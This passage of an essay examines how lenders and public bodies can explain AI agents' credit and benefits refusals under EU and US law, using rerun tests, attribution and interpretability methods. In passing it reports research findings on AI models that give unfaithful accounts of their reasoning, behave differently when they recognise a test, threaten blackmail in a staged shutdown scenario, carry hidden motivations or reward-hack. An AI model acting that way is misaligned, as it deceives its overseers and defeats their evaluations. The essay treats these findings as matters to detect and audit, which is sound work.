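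The wording of some duties also rules out the objection. Regulation B requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered, and the CJEU reads the GDPR as requiring an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Górski, who deals only with EU consumer credit, sensibly argues that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive calls for a justification in addition to technical information. But the article also requires an explanation of the processing's effect on the decision, and a justification that left out what the processing did would not provide one.

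The paper also suggests that language models could write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models can invent facts. The models would probably do this well, which is a reason for caution, because when a model can write a persuasive justification for either outcome, a persuasive justification is weaker evidence that anyone had a good reason.

### Using the reasoning under each body of law

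Under data protection law, a lender can use the written reasoning for part of its explanation. It can describe how the agents arrived at €310 and what they compared it with, as long as each point matches the log. It doesn't have to give every step, so it can leave out ideas the agent tried and dropped. But it can't use the text to assure the applicant that nothing else affected the decision. It also can't use the text to show that it has listed all the "main elements" of a decision under Article 86 of the AI Act, because a factor missing from the text may still be a main element.

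US credit law is harder to satisfy with written reasoning. A notice has to give the principal reasons for the decision, but written reasoning doesn't reliably rank the factors, and a factor it omits may still have affected the decision. The loan experiment suggests that the omitted factor could be one the lender may not lawfully consider. The text is a good source of candidate reasons, but a lender that copies them into a notice without further tests is guessing that they were the principal ones. EU consumer credit law doesn't require a ranking, but the lender still has to explain how the processing affected the decision, which the text alone can't establish.

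A public body can do more with the model's written reasoning, because it can adopt the text as its own statement of reasons, which a court can then review. But adopting the text doesn't prove that the grounds are genuine. If the agency had told its agent to look for reasons to close claims, it could not rebut a charge that its reasons were contrived by pointing out that the agent never mentioned the instruction. Models omit such influences so often that an omission is weak evidence that there was no influence. A text that cites an improper ground is far more useful to the claimant, because the agency would have to explain why its agent wrote it.

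## Testing which facts changed the outcome

The loan agent's written reasoning gives low disposable income as the ground for refusal, but the article about layoffs may have mattered more. The lender can investigate this with a rerun test, repeating the run many times with one fact changed and counting how often the outcome changes. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works with hosted models whose reasoning the lender can't read.

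### How the test works

The lender needs a log complete enough to restart the run from. It then:

1. restores the run, with the same model version, settings, instructions and stored tool results;
2. lets the agent decide the unchanged case *n* times;
3. changes one fact and lets the agent decide the case *n* more times;
4. compares the two refusal rates.

The unchanged runs are essential because an agent may refuse a file on one run and approve it on the next. If the lender replaced the article, repeated the run once and got an approval, it couldn't tell whether the approval was due to the replacement or to chance.

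The lender also has to restart the agent from a point before it encounters the fact being tested. The loan agent opened the article in step 6 and saved notes on its findings in step 7. If the lender replaced the article but kept the notes, the agent would still read about the layoffs. Replacing the article with a neutral one about the same employer works better than removing it, because an agent that finds nothing may search again.

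Let *p̂*₀ be the refusal rate with the original facts and *p̂*₁ the rate with one fact changed. The effect of the change is

*Δ* = *p̂*₀ − *p̂*₁,

and its standard error, which measures how much *Δ* would vary by chance if the lender repeated the whole test, is

SE = √[*p̂*₀(1 − *p̂*₀)/*n* + *p̂*₁(1 − *p̂*₁)/*n*].

The 95% interval is approximately *Δ* ± 1.96 × SE. If it includes zero, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

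### Results for the loan refusal

The figures in this example are invented. The lender restarts the agent at step 6 in every run, and later tool calls return the stored results.

| Version of the case | Refusals in 40 runs | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original facts | 36 | | | |
| Neutral article in place of the layoffs story | 14 | 0.55 | 0.089 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
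| Disposable income corrected to €410 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.083 | −0.01 to 0.31 |

If the agent had refused only because €310 is below the guideline of €350, it should have approved nearly every time once the figure was €410. It still refused in 30 of 40 runs. The test therefore doesn't show that the reason given to the applicant affected the outcome, but it does show that the unmentioned article did.

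This doesn't prove that the income error was harmless, since the interval extends to 0.31. With 100 runs of each version and the same refusal rates, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.25, and the lender would conclude that the error had a modest effect. The lender should set the number of runs in advance, because otherwise it could stop as soon as it liked the result.

The effect also depends on the size of the change. The lender raised disposable income by only €100, and raising it to €1,000 might have removed almost every refusal. To rank the principal reasons, as US law requires, the lender needs to change each fact by a comparable amount. It could use the benchmark that the commentary on Regulation B suggests for scoring systems, and set each fact to its typical value among applicants who only just passed.

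The test also cannot establish whether the layoffs article caused the refusal in the applicant's original run. In 100 runs, the lender would expect about 90 refusals with the layoffs article and 35 with the neutral one, so at least 55 of the 90 refusals, or 61%, would have depended on the layoffs article. The applicant's refusal was probably one of them, but more reruns could not confirm it.

### Where the test can mislead

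Changing a fact can change the steps the agent takes. After reading the neutral article, the agent might request a document that it never fetched in the original run, so the log would have no stored result to return. If the lender fetches the document now, the changed runs will contain newer information than the original.

Holding all the later results fixed avoids this problem but can hide part of the effect. If the layoffs article mattered mainly because it made the agent search for more bad news, a test with fixed results would miss that. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that what-if questions about agents should cover whole runs, including alternative plans and tool calls. Their argument favours letting the agent continue freely, although such a test is harder to repeat exactly. The lender should record which design it used.

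Facts can also act together. Suppose the lender tests a fourth version, with both the neutral article and the corrected income, and gets 2 refusals in 40 runs:

| Refusals in 40 runs | Layoffs article | Neutral article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disposable income of €310 | 36 | 14 |
| Disposable income of €410 | 30 | 2 |

Correcting the income lowers the refusal rate by 0.15 when the agent reads the article about the layoffs, and by 0.30 (with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.46) when it doesn't. So the miscounted transfer mattered, and the article partly masked its effect. In the extreme case, either of two facts is enough for a refusal, so changing only one makes no difference. A lender that tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

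The hosted model may have changed since the refusal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that updates, new tools and developers' modifications can make an agent behave differently from the version that passed an audit. If the lender reruns the January case in June and gets only 5 refusals in 40, it can't tell whether the model changed or the applicant was unlucky. It is safest to run the test before the refusal letter goes out.

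Some changes produce a case that could not exist. If the lender changes an applicant's age from 45 to 20 but leaves 25 years of employment in the file, the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the age. The same could happen if the lender enters €410 but leaves a breakdown that adds up to €310. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that agents may change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and contradictions like these make it more likely that they will recognise one.

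Finally, a lender that tests many facts will get some false alarms. If it tests ten facts that have no effect, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is roughly 40%. The lender should retest any fact that stands out, using fresh runs, before naming it as a reason.

### When identical runs disagree

The agent approved the loan in 4 of 40 runs with the original facts, so about one in ten applicants with this exact file would have got it.

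Freiesleben and colleagues consider a similar disagreement among scoring models. The models come from the same selection process and perform about equally well, so the lender has no good reason to prefer any of them. Suppose 90% of these models refuse an applicant and 10% approve. One of the two groups must be wrong. Even if it is the smaller one, a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think that lenders should tell applicants about such disagreement, and that the GDPR's right to an explanation arguably covers it.

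The argument seems to apply to an agent too, because the lender has even less reason to prefer one run of the same agent to another. It assumes that the file has one correct answer by the lender's own standards. If the lender replies that either answer is acceptable in a borderline case, then chance decided the application, and the lender would struggle to present that as a reason for refusing.

Article 15 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act and Regulation B do not mention differences in outcome between identical runs, so their legal effect is uncertain. An applicant could argue that a random element is part of the procedure the lender "actually applied". They could also cite the GDPR's preamble, which calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors. A public body would be more open to legal challenge, because a claimant could argue that closing one claim while keeping an identical one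 open is arbitrary.

Loan officers are inconsistent too, but nobody can test an officer on the same file 40 times, because the officer would remember it. It still seems fair to expect more consistency from an agent, because the lender can improve it cheaply by running the agent five times and following the majority. If each run has a 90% chance of refusal, the majority will refuse about 99% of the time. If each run has a 35% chance, as with the neutral article, the majority will still refuse about 24% of the time. Voting helps less in close cases, so a lender would do better to send a file to a loan officer when the runs disagree.

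### Counterfactual explanations

A rerun test checks a fact that the lender already suspects changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals, which work back from the outcome to a small change that would have reversed it. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher.

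For a scoring model, let *x* be the applicant's recorded features, *d̂* the model's decision and ‖·‖ a measure of distance between two sets of features. The counterfactual is the *x*′ that minimises

‖*x*′ − *x*‖, subject to *d̂*(*x*′) ≠ *d̂*(*x*).

In practice, software usually searches for a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest. According to Huang and Grote, the method needs little computation, works without examining the model's internals and gives results that ordinary people understand. It is also close to the CJEU's suggestion of describing how different data would have changed the result.

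Each part of the formula is harder to apply to an agent. There is no obvious way to measure whether a different news article is a smaller change than an extra €40 a month. The agent can decide differently on the same facts, so the lender has to use a refusal rate and choose how low it must fall. The search also takes many runs, such as 20,000 to test 500 candidate changes 40 times each.

Another problem is that several counterfactuals may be true at once, and the lender decides which to disclose. "You would have been approved with €400 more a month" might be accurate and still conceal the article. Advising the applicant to free up €40 would probably be wrong, since the agent usually refused even when disposable income was €100 higher.

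Huang and Grote also find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting mistakes in data or computation, which would include the miscounted transfer. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, and Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar. The loan applicant could then ask what the agent would have decided if it had treated the €100 as savings. At 40 runs per question, five questions would take 200 runs, in addition to the 40 runs with the facts unchanged. The lender might object that the answers expose proprietary information, which is one reason to limit the number of questions.

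### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each fact a number for its share in the outcome. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let *F* be a set of *k* facts. For any group *S* of these facts, let *v*(*S*) be the refusal rate when the facts in *S* have the values the agent actually used and the others have neutral or corrected values. The share of fact *i* is

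*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not contain *i*. In other words, one adds the facts one by one in every possible order, notes how much the refusal rate rises when fact *i* joins, and takes the average.

The four versions of the loan case are enough to calculate the shares of two facts. With the neutral article and the corrected income, the refusal rate is 0.05. Adding the layoffs article raises the rate by 0.70 if it is added first (from 0.05 to 0.75) and by 0.55 if it is added second (from 0.35 to 0.90), so its share is the average, 0.625. Adding the wrong income figure raises the rate by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.15 if it is added second, so its share is 0.225. The shares add up to 0.85, the full difference between 0.90 and 0.05.

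Shapley values include joint effects that tests of single facts miss, but they quickly become expensive as the number of facts grows. For ten facts with 40 runs per version, changing one fact at a time takes 11 × 40 = 440 runs, while testing all combinations takes 2¹⁰ × 40 = 40,960. If a run cost €0.50, the lender would pay €220 for the first test and €20,480 for the second, to explain one refusal. A practical compromise is to test the ten facts singly, then combinations of the two or three that seem to matter.

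#### Attribution applied to agents

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution on a simple classifier and on agents' runs. The classifier sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT. When they altered the adverts slightly, the ranking of the most influential words stayed fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean no change). For a small neural network doing the same task, the correlation was only 0.61.

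For the airline customer-service agent, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to six yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent had lost track of the facts. They trained a simple model to predict success and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to its predictions. The strongest predictors were following the user's intent, keeping track of the facts and using tools correctly. But tool errors were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), possibly because the agent made them while attempting more complex actions. The high score for correct tool use therefore didn't mean that tool errors caused failures. They conclude that attribution can summarise patterns across many runs but can't reliably locate what went wrong in a single run.

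This is a fair criticism of applying SHAP to logs after the event. It applies less to Shapley values calculated from rerun tests, because in those tests the lender changes the facts itself instead of looking for correlations. The study didn't include Shapley values of this kind.

#### How attribution scores against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul rated ten explanation methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026). They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation of an individual case that names all the real influences and no others, stays stable under small changes and is short. They also read it as partly requiring resistance to manipulation.

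SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80 out of 1. It got full marks for naming the right influences, 4 out of 5 for stability and 3 for brevity. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, got 1 out of 5 for stability because repeated searches can return different answers. Two people with the same file could therefore receive different advice even if the decision was the same.

These ratings are weak evidence about loan agents. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one using published research, without running new experiments. The researchers warn against treating the ratings as proof of compliance. SHAP's full marks depend on computing exact Shapley values, which would take 40,960 runs for ten facts. Approximations that need fewer runs can be less accurate.

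### Can these methods show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanation methods can't justify overturning a decision. One of their examples uses LIME, a method that tests many cases similar to the applicant's and fits a straight-line model to the results. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That looks like a mistake, since a larger loan should be harder to repay.

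But even if the applicant's intuition is right, the result proves only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near this case, and the refusal may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that finds simple rules behind a prediction. They discuss Shapley values only briefly, and their proofs don't establish whether similar limits apply to them.

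They give more weight to a wrong fact if correcting it reverses the decision. This standard is awkward in the loan case, because the applicant can prove that the income figure was wrong, but the agent would still refuse in three out of four runs with the correct figure. The lender could say that the error changed nothing, but it would then have to defend its agent's use of the article. The applicant could respond to the article directly, for example with a letter from the employer confirming that the layoffs don't affect their department. An applicant who knew only about the income figure wouldn't know to send that letter.

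Legal research is also critical of these methods. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal experts explanations and asked how they related to the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an earlier point by Edwards and Veale that even an accurate attribution isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything. "Article: 0.625" would fail that test, but the same result in plain words, with a copy of the article, might pass.

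### Which legal criteria a rerun test meets

A rerun test is most useful where the law requires an explanation of what influenced the outcome, and much less useful where it requires a justification. According to Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, a public authority must give all the factual and legal grounds for its decision, and an experiment cannot supply the legal grounds.

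| Legal criterion | Does a rerun test meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR: how the person's data led to the result | Largely, for the facts the lender tests |
| GDPR: the procedure actually applied in this case | In part, because the test measures how the agent usually treats the file |
| AI Act, Article 86: the main elements of the decision | Largely, if these are the things that could have changed the outcome |
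| Regulation B: the principal reasons | Largely, if the lender tests all the likely factors with comparable changes |
| Consumer Credit Directive: the logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | In part, because the test shows which facts mattered but not how the agent reasoned from them |
| Administrative law: all factual and legal grounds | No, though it can cast doubt on a stated ground |

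A public body can use the test to find out whether its agent took account of something it should have. In the benefits case, the agency could rerun the claim repeatedly with and without the employer's letter about back pay. If the agent closed the claim about equally often either way, that would be good evidence that it had ignored the letter. The agent's written reasoning could not establish that.

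Whoever chooses the facts to test has a lot of control over the result. A lender that suspects its agent of penalising applicants for their religion has little incentive to test for it, because a clear effect would be evidence of discrimination. A regulator with access to the log could order that test, provided the same version of the model is still available.

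## What analysis of the model's internals can add

The rerun tests in the loan example showed that the article about layoffs raised the refusal rate, but not how the agent interpreted it. They also depended on someone suspecting the article. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might help with both problems, because anything in the file that affects what the model writes does so through those computations.

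Analysis of the model's internals could also examine the applicant's own run. If the lender has kept everything the model read and wrote, feeding that text back through the same model version reproduces the original internal activity, apart from small rounding differences. A rerun test can only produce new runs and compare how often they end in refusal.

### How the methods work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Single units in these layers, called neurons, often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that match a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

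Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, and labelled features by looking at texts that activated them.
2. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and, finally, the next token. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.
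3. They removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced some of the features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The last stage matters because the graph describes the substitute, which imitates the original imperfectly.

When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, though the graph also showed a shortcut that skipped it.

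Probes, which researchers also use to look for early commitment to an answer, are much cheaper than graphs. To build one, a developer collects activations from texts with and without some property, such as a mention of religion, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If *h* is a list of activations and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, the simplest probe calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*.

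A high score indicates that the model has represented the property, but not that the property affected the output. To test that, researchers change the activations, for example by replacing the pattern *v*_A for one concept with an equally strong pattern *v*_B for another:

*h*′ = *h* − *c* *v*_A + *c* *v*_B,

where *c* is the strength of the original pattern. If the output changes in the expected way, the model was using the concept.

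### What tracing has found

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

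In one of the successes, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One produced a rough estimate of 92, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

That description is a good justification, since anyone can follow the school method and get 95, but it is a false account of what caused the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating human explanations but learn to do sums separately, so the explanation need not match the calculation. A mismatch is harmless for a sum, which anyone can check. It would matter more if an agent assessed a loan application one way and described how a loan officer would have assessed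 it.

Tracing can sometimes show whether a model reached its answer by the steps it wrote down. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that led to the hinted answer.

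The poems in the study suggest that a model can settle on a conclusion early and then write text that leads to it. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found features for the rhyming word before the model had started the line. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model wrote a line ending in that word 70% of the time. An early lean towards refusal could shape the loan agent's reasoning in the same way, but the poetry results can't be used to estimate how often that happens in credit decisions.

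### Reading activations as words

Two methods from 2026 produce words instead of diagrams. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes two models trained together. The first model turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards them when the reconstruction *ĥ* is close to *h*, on the theory that a text that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation.

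The texts can reveal traits that a user never stated. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the texts included a user's gender or occupation where the model could infer it from context. This is promising for lenders, because a model can infer an applicant's sex from a name or a list of purchases even when it has been removed from the file.

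But the training doesn't directly reward faithful texts, and some are wrong. Anthropic found texts that described phrases absent from the prompt. A lender could catch that kind of mistake by checking the log, but couldn't use the log to check a text indicating that the agent doubted the applicant's job security. Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods. A critical forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the text.

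Anthropic also tested the method on a model that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method, compared with under 3% with other tools. Even with the method, at least 85% of attempts failed, so an audit that found no improper motive would be weak evidence that there was none.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the other method, the J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active, even if the model never writes them. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer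 from 8 to 6.

The J-lens patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model almost entirely lost its ability to do multi-step reasoning, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions and classify sentiment about as well as before. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

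This leaves a serious gap for credit decisions. The J-lens has a fair chance of showing what an agent relied on when it refuses a loan after several steps of reasoning. But if the agent does something closer to quickly classifying the applicant as risky, the cause of the refusal may lie in activity the lens doesn't cover.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-lens detects something significant, but warns that it's easy to read too much into results interpreted after the event. The lists also contain noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version of the J-lens that more reliably detects intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

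### How far this is from a legal explanation

An attribution graph explains one token. Suppose the loan agents wrote 3,000 tokens during the run. At three hours per graph, tracing them all would take 9,000 hours, or about five years of one specialist's working time, and most of the graphs would probably explain little. An investigator would start with the token that records the refusal, but that token may depend mainly on the sentence just before it, which compares €310 with €350. To find out whether the article mattered, the investigator would have to trace why the agent wrote that sentence, then what influenced the notes it drew on, and so on back to step 6.

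Zhu and colleagues argue that interpretability methods developed for static models fit poorly with systems whose decisions build on one another. The problem is worse when one agent hands work to another. In a graph of the first agent, the €310 is just part of the text it received, so the miscounted savings transfer would not appear. The lender can find that mistake without interpretability, though, because the log already records how the second agent sorted the transactions.

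The 2025 graphs are also poor at explaining why something had no effect. Models use attention layers to move information from one part of the text to another, and the graphs take the pattern of attention as given. If the benefits agent's attention layers never moved the relevant information from the employer's letter, the graph could show that the letter's features had no influence, but not why the information wasn't moved.

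An adverse action notice also has to name a factor such as reported layoffs at the applicant's employer, and a feature isn't a fact about the applicant. A feature that someone has labelled "financial risk" might be active because of the article, the bank statements or the lender's own instructions, so someone has to connect it to a fact in the file and show that the connection is real. Few lenders employ anyone who could do this. The applicant couldn't use the graph, and the CJEU has held that a complex formula is not an explanation. The lender would have to explain any finding to the applicant in ordinary words and keep the technical work as evidence for a regulator or court.

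For most lenders, the more immediate obstacle is access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Calculating activations requires the weights, and providers of hosted models don't share them. The tracing software that Anthropic (2025) released works on models with openly available weights. Anthropic has also released code for both of the 2026 methods, with demonstrations on open models. A lender that wants to investigate its agent's internals therefore has to choose a downloadable model before the agent makes its first decision.

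A lender using a hosted model could ask the provider to do the analysis, if their contract allows it. The provider can read the full written reasoning as well as the activations, but it has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the work. A regulator could reduce that problem by specifying the test and watching the provider run it, without receiving the weights.

### Checking for a protected characteristic

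These methods could now help test whether an agent uses a characteristic that the law forbids it to consider, such as religion. On a downloadable model, an auditor could train a probe to detect when the model represents an applicant's religion, then suppress that representation and count how many decisions change.

Finding a representation of religion in a model does little to show that the model discriminates. A model that reads a bank statement with monthly payments to a church will probably represent religion in some way, just as a loan officer would notice the payments. The evidence of discrimination is the decisions that change when the auditor suppresses that representation. The auditor should also suppress an unrelated pattern equally strongly for comparison, because disturbing the activations in any way might change some decisions.

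Deleting a sentence about religion from the file leaves other clues, such as names, shops and charities. Suppressing the model's internal pattern for religion could remove the effect of many of these clues at once, including ones the auditor hadn't noticed. But if the decision stays the same, the model may still be using religion through activity that the auditor didn't suppress, as with the model that went on writing Spanish.

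This tests the system but can't settle one applicant's case. In the earlier loan experiment, mentioning a minority religion changed the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. If about half of applications succeed, comparing 2,500 decisions with the pattern to 2,500 without it gives a margin of error of roughly 2.8 points, just enough to detect such an effect. With 40 runs of each version of one applicant's file, the margin would be about 22 points.

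### Testing a stated reason in a dispute

Larger effects are within reach in a single case. Suppose the loan applicant takes the lender to court, and the lender insists that its agent refused only because of disposable income. A court-appointed expert restarts the downloadable model at step 6, leaves the article in place and suppresses the patterns connected with layoffs. These results are invented:

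| Version | Refusals in 40 runs |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 36 |
| Layoffs patterns suppressed | 15 |
| Unrelated patterns suppressed equally strongly | 35 |

The lender's claim would be hard to maintain. The earlier test with a neutral article showed only that something in the original article mattered, while this test points to the layoffs. If suppressing the layoffs patterns had left 34 refusals, the expert would look for another cause, such as an instruction hidden on the web page. The J-lens might help detect such an instruction, since "injection" and "fake" were among the active words when Claude read search results containing a planted attack.

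Anthropic ran a similar test on its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, but it never resorted to blackmail. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and similar ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising a test. The scenario was artificial, but a disputed refusal raises the same question of whether a particular consideration affected what the model did.

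An expert would still have to defend the choice of patterns and their labels under cross-examination. In Lindsey and colleagues' work, the example closest to a decision about a person is a medical case with textbook symptoms and an obvious diagnosis, which is little evidence of the error rate on a messy credit file. For now, such a finding seems usable only alongside a rerun test that supports the same conclusion.

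### Will the methods get much better?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the most optimistic view. In it, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. In an older image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% did. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

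If that is right, investigators could study a model directly rather than through an imperfect substitute, and AI agents could do much of the work. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they found that single neurons in open models detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to their closed models.

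The sceptics include some of the field's founders. According to Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on narrower problems where it could measure progress.

Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

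The narrower aim may be more useful for explaining decisions. A court doesn't need a complete account of a model to decide whether an article about layoffs affected a refusal. Probes are already practical for questions this narrow. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when an agent is cheating to get a better score. A lender could in principle run a probe for religion on every application, with far less computation than a graph requires.

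Lindsey also reports that the need for this analysis is growing, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its text therefore reveals less about how it reached an answer. Anthropic's team increasingly investigates incidents by asking which parts of the context drove a model's decision, much as a refused applicant would. The team can do this because it has the model's weights and the specialists to analyze them, which a lender using a hosted model lacks.

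## Writing the explanation, and what to do when none can be supported

When the lender writes to the loan applicant, it may have a complete log and a set of rerun tests, but the applicant can't use either. The lender has to pick out the facts that decided the case and present them so that the applicant can check and respond to them.

Assume nobody at the lender has noticed the miscounted savings transfer. The lender tested a disposable income of €410 only because that is comfortably above its €350 guideline.

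### Choosing the reasons

The letter's reasons should be the facts that clearly changed the refusal rate in the rerun tests. The article about layoffs changed it on its own, and disposable income changed it once a neutral article replaced the one about layoffs. The letter should therefore give both, with the article first.

If the lender concludes from the tests that it shouldn't have used the article, it has to decide the application again without it. Just leaving the article out of the letter would make the letter false.

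Each reason needs a source. An applicant who gets a copy of the article can see whether it is about the right company. For a total such as €310, the source includes the payments it was calculated from, since nobody can check the total without them.

The letter should also explain what would have changed the result, but a true reason can lead to bad advice. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals by seven systems of fixed rules, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family couldn't get public housing both because its assets exceeded $100,000 and because it owned a suitable home. The model mentioned only the assets. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again.

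The paper gives an exact test for this failure. Let *C* be the facts an explanation cites that the applicant can change, and let *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal. Changing the cited facts can reverse the refusal if and only if

*C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*.

In other words, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from every set. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of explanations that gave one complete, correct reason failed this test. The strongest models passed it in 92% to 99% of such refusals, but averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

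Passing the test shows only that some change to the cited facts would work, which may not be the change the model recommends. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations.

A loan agent has no fixed rules, so the lender can't apply the formula exactly, but it can rerun the case to test its advice. A letter giving disposable income as the only reason would fail in much the same way as the housing letter, because the agent usually refused even when that income was €100 higher.

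### Three versions of the letter

The shortest version is a bare formula:

> Following an automated assessment, we are unable to offer you a loan because your disposable income does not meet our lending criteria.

The second recites all 12 steps:

> Our system read your application (1) and planned its checks (2). It fetched your credit score (3) and six months of bank statements (4), searched the web for your employer (5), opened an article about layoffs there (6) and saved notes (7). It passed your statements to a second system (8), which sorted 400 transactions into categories (9) and reported disposable income of €310 a month (10). Our system compared this with our guideline of €350 (11) and refused the loan (12).

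The third uses the test results:

> We have refused your loan application. An AI system made this decision and no employee reviewed it. The main reason was the enclosed news article about layoffs at your employer, which the system found on the web. The second was your disposable income, which we calculated as €310 a month from your bank statements for July to December. Our guideline is €350. We counted these monthly payments as spending: rent (€780), car loan (€140), transfer to account ending 4417 (€100), and the others on the enclosed list. The system does not always give the same answer. We ran your application 40 times, and the system approved it 4 times. With a neutral article about your employer, it approved the application 26 times out of 40. With the original article and €100 more disposable income, it approved it 10 times, and with both changes, 38 times. If the article is wrong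 or does not affect your job, you can send us evidence, such as a letter from your employer. If we have misread a payment, you can tell us which one. A loan officer with the power to approve your loan will then review your application. Contact details are below. We do not report refusals to other lenders.

The table marks each letter against the standards from earlier sections. For US law, read the amounts as dollars.

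| Standard | Bare formula | All 12 steps | Tested reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fails: omits the article and how the lender reached its figure | Fails: lists events without explaining which affected the result | Probably meets it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails: omits a main element | Partly: describes the AI's role but does not pick out the main elements | Probably meets it |
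| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Fails: does not explain the assessment | Partly: describes the process but not its effect on the decision | Probably meets it, though using the article may have been unlawful |
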